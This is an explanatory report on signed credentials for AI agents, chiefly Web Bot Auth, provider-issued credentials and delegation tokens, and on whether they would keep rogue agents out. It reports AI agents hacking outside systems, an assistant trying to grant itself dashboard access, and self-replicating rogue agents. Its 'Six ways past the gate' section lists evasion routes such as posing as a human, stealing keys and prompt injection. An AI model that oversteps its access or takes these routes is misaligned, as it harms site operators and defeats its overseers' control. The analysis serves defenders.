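# Whether cryptographic agent authentication would keep rogue AI agents out

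## Rogue agents, digital signatures and the ways past an identity check

Cryptographic agent authentication methods let an AI agent prove to a website or payment network that it holds a particular secret key, which is meant to show which company is behind the agent. An AI agent is a program, now usually driven by a large language model, that takes actions for someone, such as reading pages, filling in forms, running other software and buying things. Websites have long recognised automated visitors by the name a program gives and the network address it connects from. But anyone can copy the name, and many cloud customers rent addresses from the same pool. Websites, AI companies and payment networks are therefore introducing signed credentials, partly in the hope that these will help keep rogue agents out.

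A rogue agent is an AI agent outside the control of any person or organisation accountable for it. It may have escaped from the company that ran it, someone may have copied it, or it may never have been under anyone's control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a population of agents copy themselves, find their own computing power and keep running without anyone's authorisation. Investigators could still attribute these agents' actions to the organisation that first deployed them, but the agents count as rogue because nobody there controls them any longer. The security organisation OWASP (2025) uses the term differently. Its list of the ten main risks of agent software puts misalignment, concealment and self-directed action under "Rogue Agents", which would include an agent that hides its mistakes from a company still able to switch it off.

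The question became practical in 2026, when AI companies' own agents reached outside systems without permission. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the agents used credentials third parties had left publicly exposed. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

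### What a signature proves

A digital signature relies on two keys. The owner keeps the signing key secret and publishes the public key. Whoever has the signing key can compute a signature, a number that fits only the message it was computed from, for any message. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature fits its message, but cannot practically use that key to produce one.

Suppose an agent orders one pair of size 42 boots from a shoe shop, to be sent to 12 Mill Lane. The agent's software first reduces the text of the order to a short number, the digest, using a method that gives a different digest if anyone changes the text. It then signs the digest. This example uses RSA, one of the older signature methods, with numbers far smaller than real ones. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, the signing key is 7, and the digest is 4. The agent computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and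 keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature, which it sends with the order. The shop computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The check succeeds because this matches the digest that the shop works out for itself from the order.

Suppose someone changes the address to 90 Dock Road before the order reaches the shop. The altered order has a different digest, say 9, but the signature still gives 4, so the shop refuses the order. To sign the altered order, that person would need the 7, which is easy to find by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use a number of 600 digits or more, which nobody knows how to split with any existing computer.

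The example works only because the agent signed the text of the order. A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the working draft of the Web Bot Auth standard for signing automated web requests, allows a signature that covers little more than the name of the site. Until that signature expires, anyone who observes the request can send the same signature to the same site with a different order attached. This reuse of a captured message or signature is called replay. The shop can therefore conclude from a valid signature only that someone holding a key published at a given web address signed the covered parts of this message at some point before it arrived.

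Much software relies on bearer tokens, which are weaker than signatures. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving that they hold a key. If the agent had sent a token with its order, the change of address would have gone through, because nothing ties the token to the order. Anyone who copied the token from a log file could also have used it to place orders. A signing key, by contrast, never has to leave its owner's machine. That advantage shrinks when an agent reuses one signature for many requests, because a reused signature is in effect a bearer token until it expires.

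Bearer tokens are already common in systems that use agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are long-lived secret strings that work as bearer tokens, while only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that some production systems store tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents to use, and recommends lifetimes of minutes. Moving such systems to signatures would be a real gain in security, whether or not it kept rogue agents out.

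### Three questions at the gate

A verifier is any website, network or intermediary that checks a credential. It may check who holds a key, whether the claim behind the key is true, and what the agent is allowed to do. Authentication covers only the first of these, by checking that a requester controls the credential it presents. Deciding what an authenticated requester may do is authorization. The verifier's confidence that the claim is true depends on enrolment, the checks that somebody made before issuing the credential or registering the key, and on how far the verifier trusts the issuer who made them.

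Suppose the key for the boots order is at the web address of Brightcart, which describes itself as a shopping assistant with two million customers and says the order is for one of them, a Ms Okafor. The signature is valid, so the shop knows that a holder of Brightcart's key signed the order. It doesn't know whether Brightcart is a company or a page that somebody put up this morning, or whether Ms Okafor exists. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also doesn't show whether the agent is benign.

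Grant, then, that Brightcart is real, that it enrolled with an issuer who looked at its company papers, and that Ms Okafor is a customer. She told her agent to spend no more than £60, and the boots cost £140. Every signature is still valid. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, put the point as a non-implication:

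AuthN(A) ⇏ AuthZ(A, α, res, c, P)

Authenticating an agent does not establish that the policy allows it to take a particular action on a particular resource in a particular context. Delegation, in which a person gives an agent limited authority to act for her, does not establish this either. Ms Okafor did authorise her agent to buy boots, but whether this purchase falls within that authority depends on the price, the date and perhaps what else the agent has bought this week. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose attaching a cryptographic proof to each request to show that it satisfies the policy. Their prototype does not yet tie the proof to the context, which would include a weekly spending limit.

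Permission for one step also does not extend to the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to read a document but not to send it to anyone. Similarly, when a shop lets Brightcart's agent place an order, that does not give the agent permission to download Ms Okafor's purchase history.

Both gaps arise from the nature of the signer. A language model can give different outputs to the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, as Otsuka and colleagues observe. *PCM* (2026), which describes a protocol for signed messages between agents, states that the verifier checks only that the signer signed, not whether the signer was right. The protocol's guarantees rest on a part of the system that excludes the model, its prompt and the outputs of its tools.

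### Six ways past the gate

An agent that ought not to get in can try any of the following.

1. Send unsigned requests and pass for a person. The agent presents no credential and browses as a human customer would. A site that sees no signature has learned nothing about the sender, Meunier and Major point out, not even that it is automated.
2. Register a key of one's own. Making a key pair costs nothing, and the agent or its operator can publish the public key at a fresh web address. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among its threats whole swarms of agent identities, each of them individually valid.
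3. Steal a key. To the receiver, whoever holds the key is the signer.
4. Hijack a credentialed agent. An attacker hides instructions in a page or document that the agent reads (prompt injection), and the agent carries them out under its own valid signature.
5. Rent or buy a verified identity. Someone who passed enrolment honestly lets another party use the account, for money.
6. Already be a credentialed agent when one goes astray. Nobody breaks in: an agent with good credentials departs from its task, or slips out of the control of the people who run it.

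None of these requires anyone to break the cryptography. The OpenID Foundation's group likewise attributes many of the risks to failures of trust governance, such as improvised lists of approved agents and weak means of withdrawing approval, rather than to token formats or encryption algorithms. Protocol designers tend to treat such failures as outside their scope. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which human authorised an agent's action, leaves attackers who have the issuer's signing key out of its threat model because key theft is a problem of operational security. That division of labour is reasonable for engineers, but a shop that accepts an order signed with a stolen key still ships the goods.

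Different ways past an identity check suit different agents and attackers. An agent that has escaped, or that never had an accountable owner, starts with no credential, so it has to pass for a person or else register for, steal or rent a credential. An attacker, human or machine, who wants to use somebody else's agent can hijack it. An agent that goes astray after being given access is already past the check. These routes can also be combined, since an agent that goes astray inside one company can steal keys to another company's systems.

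There is some experimental evidence on how often agents go astray. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) presents a system that rebuilds reported agent incidents offline, each alongside a matched control that lacks only the blamed cause. The system reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 replications. When the researchers tested five current models in the same situations, the models repeated the original mistake in between 18% and 33% of runs. Harm was rare when the blamed cause was removed. Most of the incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task.

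These rates come from situations that had already gone wrong at least once, so they don't show how often a working agent fails on an average day. An agent that overlooks a hazard while its owner can still stop it is also not rogue in the strict sense. The finding still matters for credentials, because an identity check would not catch this kind of failure when the right agent is using the right key. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence did lower the harm for all five models.

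### What "keeping out" could mean

Keeping rogue agents out, in the plainest sense, means refusing their requests. Signatures let an online shop do this only if it also refuses every unsigned request. Most web requests, including those from human customers, are unsigned, so a shop that did this today would lose most of its trade. A bank's interface for registered business partners could be stricter.

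A more modest aim is to make entry harder, so that an agent can still get in but needs money, time or skill it would not have needed before. Some ways past an identity check are much easier than others. A new web address costs a few pounds, and Meunier and Major concede that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another; their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Stealing a key from protected hardware is much harder.

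Traceability means being able to find out after the event who was responsible. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent currently has no legal identity and nothing records the person behind it, although that person is liable once the agent has acted. Credentials could supply the missing record, but current practice often obscures who acted. The OpenID Foundation's group reports that some insurance companies' agents make claim decisions while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then show a person deciding, so if such an agent misbehaves, an investigator cannot tell from them whether the adjuster or the software did it.

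Finally, keeping rogue agents out may mean quickly cutting off their access after the identity check has failed. A verifier that learns of a leaked key can stop accepting it, and under *PCM* it also treats whatever it accepted since the leak as unverified. Honest senders who relied on the same key have to start again with a new one.

A scheme may do well on one of these counts and badly on another, so signed web requests, company-issued credentials and payment-network credentials should each be judged on all four. If a thief signs an order with a key stolen from Brightcart, the shop does not block it, and getting in was only as hard as stealing the key. The order can be traced to Brightcart, which did not place it but may be able to work out how it lost the key. The shop can shut the thief out by rejecting the key, but that also shuts out Brightcart's two million customers for a while. If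 a rogue agent registered its own key instead, rejecting that key harms nobody else. However, the order can be traced only to a web address that somebody set up last week, and the agent can return under another address the same afternoon.

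## Web Bot Auth, the scheme for signing automated web requests

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for how crawlers and AI agents sign the requests they send to websites. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core technical standards, is developing it. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, set an April 2026 deadline for submitting a finished specification. The group missed that deadline and adopted Meunier and Major's text as its working draft only on 1 September 2026, so details may still change. Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

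### One signed request

To sign the boots order, Brightcart's software adds three fields to the request's header, the block of technical details sent with every web request. `Signature-Agent` holds the web address where Brightcart publishes its keys. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with some times and labels. `Signature` holds the signature.

The software writes each covered part and its value as a line of text, adds a last line with the times and labels, and signs the result. The shop writes the same lines from the request it received and checks the signature against them.

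| Part | In the boots order | Required? | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | the shop's domain name | yes, or the page's full address | use of the signature at another site |
| `Signature-Agent` | Brightcart's web address | yes | relabelling the request as another company's |
| `created` and `expires` | 10:00 and 10:01 | yes | use after 10:01 |
| `keyid` | a fingerprint of Brightcart's public key | yes | a check against the wrong key |
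| `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | yes | passing off a signature made for some other purpose |
| `@method` and `@path` | `POST`, the checkout page | no | use on another page or for another type of request |
| `Content-Digest` | a digest of the order's text | no | a change to the order |
| `nonce` | a random number | no | a second use, if the shop remembers the number |

Because the signature covers the site's name, a dishonest shop can't reuse the request elsewhere. If the boot shop forwarded Brightcart's signed request to a bank, the bank would put its own name in the first line when checking the signature, and the check would fail.

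Protection against reuse at the same shop is weaker. Meunier and Major recommend that a signature expire within 24 hours, and the sample request in their draft lasts a little over three hours. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for operators, suggests that a minute is often enough. Encryption hides the header from anyone intercepting the traffic, so the people best placed to copy a signature run a proxy in front of the shop or can read its logs. If the signature covered only the required parts, such a person could order forty pairs of boots in Brightcart's name until it expired. If it also covered the page, the type of request and the digest, that person could only send the same order again. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and because computing one would force agents to hold a long message until it was complete instead of sending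 it piece by piece.

A nonce, a random number meant for a single use, would stop even the repeated order if the shop records the numbers it has seen. This is awkward for a site that runs on many servers, because they must all consult the same record. In June, Meunier and Major still told agents to add a nonce to their signatures. In September they dropped the advice and referred readers to the general standard for signing web messages. A shop that wants a nonce can refuse a request and send back a list of what the agent must sign. It could therefore let agents browse without a nonce or digest in their signatures and require both at the checkout.

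Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, told another IETF group that he and Jonathan Hoyland feared the mechanism might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy sent over any other connection would fail verification. The September draft keeps signatures independent of the connection. They therefore remain valid when requests pass through the proxies in front of many sites, but a copied signature can also be used on another connection.

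Checking signatures takes computing time, so a busy site may check one and then give the agent a session token for its later requests. This is a bearer token and has all the weaknesses of bearer tokens. Meunier and Major warn that it should not last longer than the signature it replaces or grant more access to the site.

To check the order, the shop needs Brightcart's public key. It takes the address from `Signature-Agent`, opens an encrypted connection to it and downloads the key directory, a short list of public keys at a reserved path. It then picks the key whose fingerprint matches `keyid` and checks the signature. The sender can write any address in the header, so the address is unverified until the download shows that whoever controls it vouches for the key. The shop can keep the directory for a while and check later orders without downloading it again.

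A shop that looks up stored keys by fingerprint alone can mistake a fraudster's order for one from Brightcart, and Brightcart would never notice. Suppose a fraudster has published his own key, and the shop stored it after an earlier visit. He now signs an order with that key but writes Brightcart's address in `Signature-Agent`. The shop finds his key, confirms that the signature matches, and attributes the order to Brightcart. Brightcart can't stop this by changing its keys, because the shop never looks at Brightcart's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require verifiers to look up the address and the key together.

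Some agents work through a browser that another company runs on its own servers. Both the agent and the browser company can sign the request, and the company's signature can cover the agent's. Together, the signatures show the website receiving the request that the browser company forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the company to act for it, because the Web Bot Auth draft leaves delegation to other standards.

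### Verified, invalid and unverified

A check has three possible results. The order is *verified* if the signature matches, the key belongs to the address and the times are right. It is *invalid* if any of these tests fails, for example because somebody changed the delivery address or sent the order at 10:05. It is *unverified* if the shop lacks the information to decide, perhaps because it couldn't reach Brightcart's directory.

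The unverified result exists because servers fail. If Brightcart's directory goes offline, its orders become unverified at every shop whose stored copy expires during the outage. Shops that treated these orders as forgeries would turn away real customers. But if shops accepted them without further checks, a rogue agent would only need to name an address that never responds. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat the result as one signal among several and to rely on their existing checks to handle the request.

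A rogue agent or its operator can get a "verified" result without anyone reviewing the setup. This takes a domain, a file on it and a key pair, which free software produces with a single command. The agent may not need its own domain, because an operator can publish keys at an ordinary page address instead of the reserved path. On a hosting service where many customers share one domain, anyone able to upload a suitable file could hold a valid identifier under the service's name.

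Meunier and Major wanted agents and sites to need no prior arrangement with each other, so nobody vets newcomers. The scheme lets a site tell that today's visitor controls the same address as last week's. This helps a shop that has dealt with Brightcart for a year, but is of little use to one seeing the name for the first time.

For agents it doesn't already know, a site has to keep its own list or rely on someone else's. The working group will not supply one, because its charter excludes tracking bots and assigning them reputations. Meunier and Major noted in June that agents and sites could share a public list, but someone would have to decide who gets onto it.

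### Cloudflare's directory of bots and agents

Cloudflare keeps such a list, and its standard advice to most websites is to admit the bots and agents it has approved. In the draft, "verified" describes the result of checking one request, but Cloudflare calls a bot "verified" after reviewing and approving its application.

An applicant first publishes a key directory and signs it with every key it contains. The signatures address a problem Hoyland raised at a working-group meeting in Montréal, where he pointed out that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address (IETF minutes, 2025). A copycat couldn't sign requests with Brightcart's key, but could try to register Brightcart's agent as its own. The applicant then submits a form with the address of its key directory and, optionally, the program names its agent uses. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, the form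 also asks whether the applicant is applying to the list of verified bots or a separate list of signed agents. Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) announced that operators can now declare how their bots use the content they collect and track an application's progress.

Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* gives three conditions for approval: the agent must identify itself securely, behave as it claims and not commit abuse. A signature can settle only the first, and the other two require someone to monitor the agent's behavior. Cloudflare can do this well because it handles traffic for so many sites, but it can judge an agent only after it has started visiting them. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a critical essay, describes manual vetting and a minimum level of traffic. The steps for registering a key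 in Cloudflare's guide do not include proof of who owns the applicant.

Biometric Update reports that by November 2026 the directory had passed 800 entries and Cloudflare was receiving about 50 applications a week, or ten each working day. A small team could probably keep up if it only compared each form with the agent's traffic. Investigating the people behind each applicant would take much longer. Cloudflare plans to require operators to show how they hold their own users to account, but it has given no date.

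A rogue agent, or someone running one, could try to get onto this list. It would need a domain, a Cloudflare account, a believable description and enough well-behaved traffic to pass, which would mainly take time. If the agent misbehaved after that, Cloudflare could remove it, and it would lose its standing at every site that relies on the list.

Cloudflare has also proposed a common format for lists of bots and agents, so that other organisations can publish their own and any web server can read them. The entries include details that operators certify themselves, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. A trade association could keep a list of shopping agents for its members, but the list's reliability would depend on the association's checks, because rogue operators can also certify their own details.

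### Agents that do not sign

Even companies that support the scheme leave some of their traffic unsigned. In May 2026 Google was signing only some of its agents' requests and told sites to keep their older checks.

Signatures can't fully prevent impersonation of an operator that signs only some of its requests. As long as some genuine Google requests arrive unsigned, a site can't reject every unsigned request that claims to come from Google. An impostor can leave the signature off and face the same checks on name and network address as before. A site could safely reject unsigned requests only for operators that promise to sign everything.

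Counting signatures also doesn't show how many agents pass as ordinary browsers, because such an agent appears in a shop's log as another customer using Chrome. Cloudflare says bots account for more than half of internet traffic, but that figure doesn't separate agents that identify themselves from those that pose as people.

Older methods of spotting disguised agents are becoming less effective. Sites recognise customers by their device, browsing session and history, but Cloudflare reports that these signals are generally lost when an agent does the browsing. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server. Puzzle tests (CAPTCHAs) show at best that a person was present when the puzzle was solved, and that person can then let an agent take over.

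Some sites refuse agents altogether. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity, a company that sells proof-of-human credentials, gives Amazon and JPMorgan Chase as examples. These sites can easily refuse an agent that signs its requests, but one that poses as a customer may get in. Operators therefore have less reason to sign their agents' requests as more sites refuse agents.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet that includes an agent of this kind, which can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a customer's instructions has the same right of access as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction barring Comet from accessing customers' Amazon accounts, but an appeals court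 put the order on hold later that month.

Web Bot Auth wouldn't have resolved the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity had a reason not to sign its agent's requests, because Amazon could then have blocked them without going to court. Amazon could at least sue Perplexity. An agent that has escaped its operator can use the same disguise, and there may be nobody to sue.

### The case for the scheme, and its critics

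Web Bot Auth does help sites manage named bots. Unlike a program name or a network address, a signature ties Brightcart's requests to a web address the company controls, wherever its agents run. Brightcart could instead share a secret with each site, but it would need a separate arrangement with every shop. With signatures, a shop can set a limit for Brightcart, keep it out of certain pages and sort its logs by an identifier that others can't copy. If Brightcart runs a price checker as well as a shopping agent and gives them separate key directories, the shop can block one and admit the other. Meunier told the Montréal meeting that he also wanted bots to get fair access to the internet.

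However, the signature makes only the operator accountable. It identifies Brightcart, not Ms Okafor, and the charter puts authenticating the end user out of scope. If one of Brightcart's two million customers uses its agent to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can identify only Brightcart, and blocking Brightcart also blocks all its other customers.

In November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed Trusted Agent Delegation to fill this gap. A site could ask for more information about the user when an action is riskier. It might ask for nothing when an agent reads a page, and for other actions it could ask for an identifier that lasts one session or one that stays with the user's account. It could require a government ID or a proof-of-human credential that follows the user everywhere for the riskiest actions. When a site reported an abusive user, the operator would have to act,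 much as email providers act on reports of spam. In early access, Cloudflare already lets some sites block a hashed user ID, a scrambled stand-in for one account, without blocking the agent for everyone. Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the coalition behind the proposal has not named its members.

Many of the critics are IETF participants. At the Montréal meeting, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected that the group had produced documents before defining the problem. The chairs dropped the planned presentations, and one chair acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about a bot's identity or only use it as a proxy for how the bot behaves, and she thought it a poor proxy. This is a serious objection in the case of rogue agents, because an agent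 that goes rogue keeps its existing identity and reputation.

Others worried about the effect on the open web. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer organisation's bot that checks the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it different prices or block it. He added that disguised bots and the sites trying to catch them might carry on as before, and the scheme would then mainly give well-resourced providers preferential access. Mark Nottingham, who restated the group's original motivation at the meeting, saw a risk that a few bots would dominate as their reputations built up over the years. John Levine compared the problem to email spam, where reputation systems are still imperfect after three decades of development.

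The Agent Community essay objects on more commercial grounds. It argues that Cloudflare extended a product for managing crawlers instead of designing an identity system for agents, and that the scheme works best for sites inside Cloudflare's own network, where one company checks the signature, applies the policy and measures the traffic. The header format offers some evidence of this dependence on Cloudflare. The September draft requires signers to write `Signature-Agent` in a newer form, but Cloudflare's guide, as of June, listed that form among the reasons for a failed check. Operators sending requests to sites behind Cloudflare therefore need to follow the version that Cloudflare has implemented, even where the draft differs.

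Besides crawlers, Web Bot Auth's charter explicitly covers agents that retrieve or use web content for a person. Lohe and Allen report in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard have built their own agent schemes on Web Bot Auth. But the charter leaves out interfaces made for programs and for traffic between agents, so it covers an agent that buys boots on a shop's website but not one that buys them through the shop's programming interface.

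Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose an alternative that lets a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. The IETF (2026) allotted 40 minutes each to their draft and Meunier and Major's on the agenda for the group's July meeting. The anonymous version would suit Gillmor's price checker, but it would lose much of the traceability that makes signatures attractive against rogue agents, since a site couldn't tell from a request alone which operator to complain to.

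### Staying unsigned or registering a new key

An agent that doesn't sign its requests faces the same defences a site already had. Meunier and Major write that the draft gives a site no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. The charter excludes methods for distinguishing bots that don't take part from browsers used by people.

If every honest bot signed its requests, a site could refuse any unsigned request that its other checks mark as automated, without turning away a search engine. An unsigned agent could then no longer pass for a harmless bot and would have to pass for a person. But people's browsers don't sign their requests either, so an agent could still get in by posing as one, as Amazon accused Comet of doing.

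An agent that registers its own key gets an identifier with no history, and sites can differ in how they treat it. Under one approach that PPC Land describes, a site admits all signed traffic by default and lowers the limit for senders that make too many requests. The agent would get ordinary access to such a site until somebody noticed it, and could then move to a new address. It may not need to buy another domain, because each ordinary web page that holds keys counts as a separate identifier. If the limit is 100 requests an hour for each identifier, an agent with fifty such pages could make 5,000 requests an hour. A site can prevent this by applying one limit to the agent's whole domain, but if that domain belongs to a shared hosting service, the limit would also penalise the service's other customers.

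If a site admits only agents in Cloudflare's directory, a new key won't grant access until Cloudflare approves it. In the meantime, the agent would have to build up a record of traffic and behave as described, and it would leave behind an account and a domain that could give an investigator a starting point. A patient human operator might think that worthwhile, but an agent that has just escaped and wants to rent a server within hours would more likely send its requests unsigned.

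## Credentials that AI companies and cloud platforms issue to agents

Few people who use an AI agent will publish a key for it. Usually the company that runs the agent, or rents it a browser or a server, signs its requests or issues it a credential. Websites then see a name they already know, so the agent doesn't need its own reputation. A rogue agent could benefit in the same way if it became a customer or was already running on the company's machines.

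### Who holds the keys

OpenAI signs the requests that ChatGPT's agent sends from a browser on OpenAI's servers. According to *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI's guide for site owners, all of these requests carry the name `https://chatgpt.com`, and sites can check the signatures against the keys OpenAI publishes at that address.

Two requests from August 2025 suggest that OpenAI uses the same key to sign requests from different customers' agents. Castle, which sells bot-detection software, and the programmer Simon Willison each sent ChatGPT's agent to a web page and recorded the request it made. The requests were three days apart and carried the same key fingerprint, and the key directory that Castle downloaded listed only that key. A site that received both requests could have told that OpenAI signed them, but not that they came from two different customers.

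Both signatures were valid for an hour and covered the site, the page and the type of request. Castle describes such signatures as tied to the request's content, but the signature on its own request didn't cover the data submitted. Each signature also included a nonce to prevent reuse.

In August 2026, OpenAI told site owners that its browser couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments. By late November, it was encouraging partner sites to let the browser through their sign-in and checkout pages. The signing method is the same, but a shop that relies on it now risks a fraudulent order, whereas before it risked little more than an unwanted page view.

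Google signs requests from some of the agents it hosts, under the name `agent.bot.goog`. It added these agents to its public list of crawlers in March 2026, according to its *Changelog*, and published instructions for checking their signatures in May. In *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer a request first, check the signature afterwards and penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. That is reasonable for a news page but would be a poor way to handle a bank transfer, because a rogue agent may need only one request.

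Some companies sign requests from agents they don't run. Browserbase rents out browsers on its servers, and its customers' agents control those browsers remotely. When it announced its partnership with Cloudflare, Browserbase promised to "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents" cryptographically, but the signature can show only that a request came from one of Browserbase's browsers.

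Amazon's cloud browser can sign requests too. Programs on Amazon's cloud often share a role, which is a named set of permissions, so a record of what the role did may not show which program did it. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes an Amazon preview that gives each workload, meaning one running program, its own identity, based on what the Amazon service running it attests. The workload can present that identity to an outside service as a signed token or as a certificate. The certificate is safer because using it also requires the matching key, while anyone who obtains the token can use it.

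Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in 2025, gives an agent its own entry in the directory where a company keeps its employees' accounts. Such identities mainly help a company control its own agents, and an outside website that an agent visits, such as a boot shop's, may never receive them.

| Credential | Who signs | What it covers | What the signer can know about the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
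| ChatGPT's cloud browser | OpenAI | all customers' agents, under one name | the account and the instructions it gave |
| Google-Agent | Google | some of the agents Google hosts, under one name | the user's Google account, if signed in |
| Browserbase's browsers | Browserbase | browsers that customers' agents control | the account and the pages visited, but not the model in charge |
| Amazon's workload identity | Amazon | one running program | the cloud account, but not the program's own users |
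| Entra Agent ID | Microsoft | one agent | the company that registered it |

A website checking one of these signatures normally learns nothing from the last column.

It is harder for providers to sign requests from agents that work in a customer's own browser. Anthropic's Claude can work this way through a Chrome extension. Its requests then come from the customer's computer and use the customer's logins. If a provider put a shared signing key in such an extension, any customer could extract it and use it to sign anything.

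Meta's agent, Muse, uses the newer Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. Meta released it on 13 November 2026 with Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. Under Poppy, an agent that arrives at a company's site identifies itself and finds out what it may do there. According to *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work*, a post by the website-analytics company Fullstory, Meta has turned Poppy on for everyone who uses Muse, and Shopify has turned it on for all its merchants. Fullstory expects some agents to still use the ordinary pages without identifying themselves.

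### One name for a million customers

Suppose a platform signs for a million customers' agents under one name, and a hundred of those customers use their agents to test stolen card numbers at a ticket shop. Like the bank that could identify only Brightcart, the shop has to either refuse all million customers, including the 999,900 who did nothing wrong, or admit the card testers too. Limiting requests doesn't help much, because if the shop allows the platform a thousand checkout attempts an hour, the card testers can use them all and lock out the platform's other customers.

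The shop can admit agents to its event listings and refuse them at the checkout, since Cloudflare's controls let a site set different rules for different pages. If it requires customers to log in before buying, it can also close the card testers' accounts. A shared name is most harmful where strangers can act without an account of their own, as in a guest checkout or in password guessing, where the account under attack belongs to the victim.

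Giving each customer a separate key would let the shop block only the hundred. But if Ms Okafor's agent used the same key everywhere, the ticket shop, her bank and a newspaper could compare their logs and track her across all three. A provider could avoid this by giving each site a different identifier for her. The shop could then block her without learning which customer she was at the bank. The provider would have to keep track of which identifiers belonged to her, and sites would have to trust it not to give a banned customer a new one.

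### Naming the user or the instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up, for example, its safety certifications and whom to contact to shut it down. A ticket shop could then report one session, and the provider could stop it without affecting other customers. The shop would learn less from a safety certification, because it could show how the model performed in tests, but the model may now be working under untested instructions.

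*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South and colleagues (2025), proposes a system that also identifies the person. It builds on OAuth, the common standard for granting software access to an account, and uses three tokens: one identifies the user, one describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets limits. For the boots, the tokens might name Ms Okafor, identify Brightcart's shopping agent and allow one purchase of up to £60 before Friday. A shop that checked the delegation token would refuse the £140 boots. It would still accept a £55 pair in the wrong size, because all three tokens would be valid and the price would be within the limit.

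Narrow limits matter because an agent can overstep without meaning harm. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a workplace assistant whose job was to file requests for access to documents and dashboards. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried within seconds to grant the access itself. The article recommends a permission that records the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and a single permitted action, works once and expires if unused. For riskier actions, the user should confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey, because otherwise the agent may be able to approve its own request.

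The shop also has to match the person a provider names to one of its own customers, which creates a new way to steal an account. If the shop linked an agent to Ms Okafor's account just because Brightcart vouched that its user has her email address, any provider the shop trusts could take over any account by naming its owner's address. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, advises developers to make the customer confirm the link the first time. After that, the shop can recognise her by the provider's name and the permanent identifier the provider gave her, both of which are in the credential.

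Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity published Trusted Agent Delegation on 5 November 2026. Biometric Update lists four levels of identification under it, and the ticket shop could treat a card tester differently at each level.

| Level | Identifier the site receives | What the shop could do about a card tester |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none for the user | limit or block the whole agent |
| Session | one that ties a session's requests to one agent instance | end the session, though the tester can start another |
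| Account | a lasting one from the operator or a third party | block it until the tester opens a new account |
| Unique | one that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or proof-of-human credential | block the person, who would then need somebody else's identity |

A user who changes accounts often would have no history, and sites could treat that lack of history as a warning sign. But an honest new customer would also have none at first.

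The proposal does not yet define a credential that a shop could check. The coalition behind it plans to study existing protocols and take well-defined problems to the IETF, but has given no dates. Rijo notes that Cloudflare's paper mainly concerns agents hosted away from the user's device and treats local agents separately. A rogue agent running on its own server would have no operator to supply the user identifiers or act on complaints.

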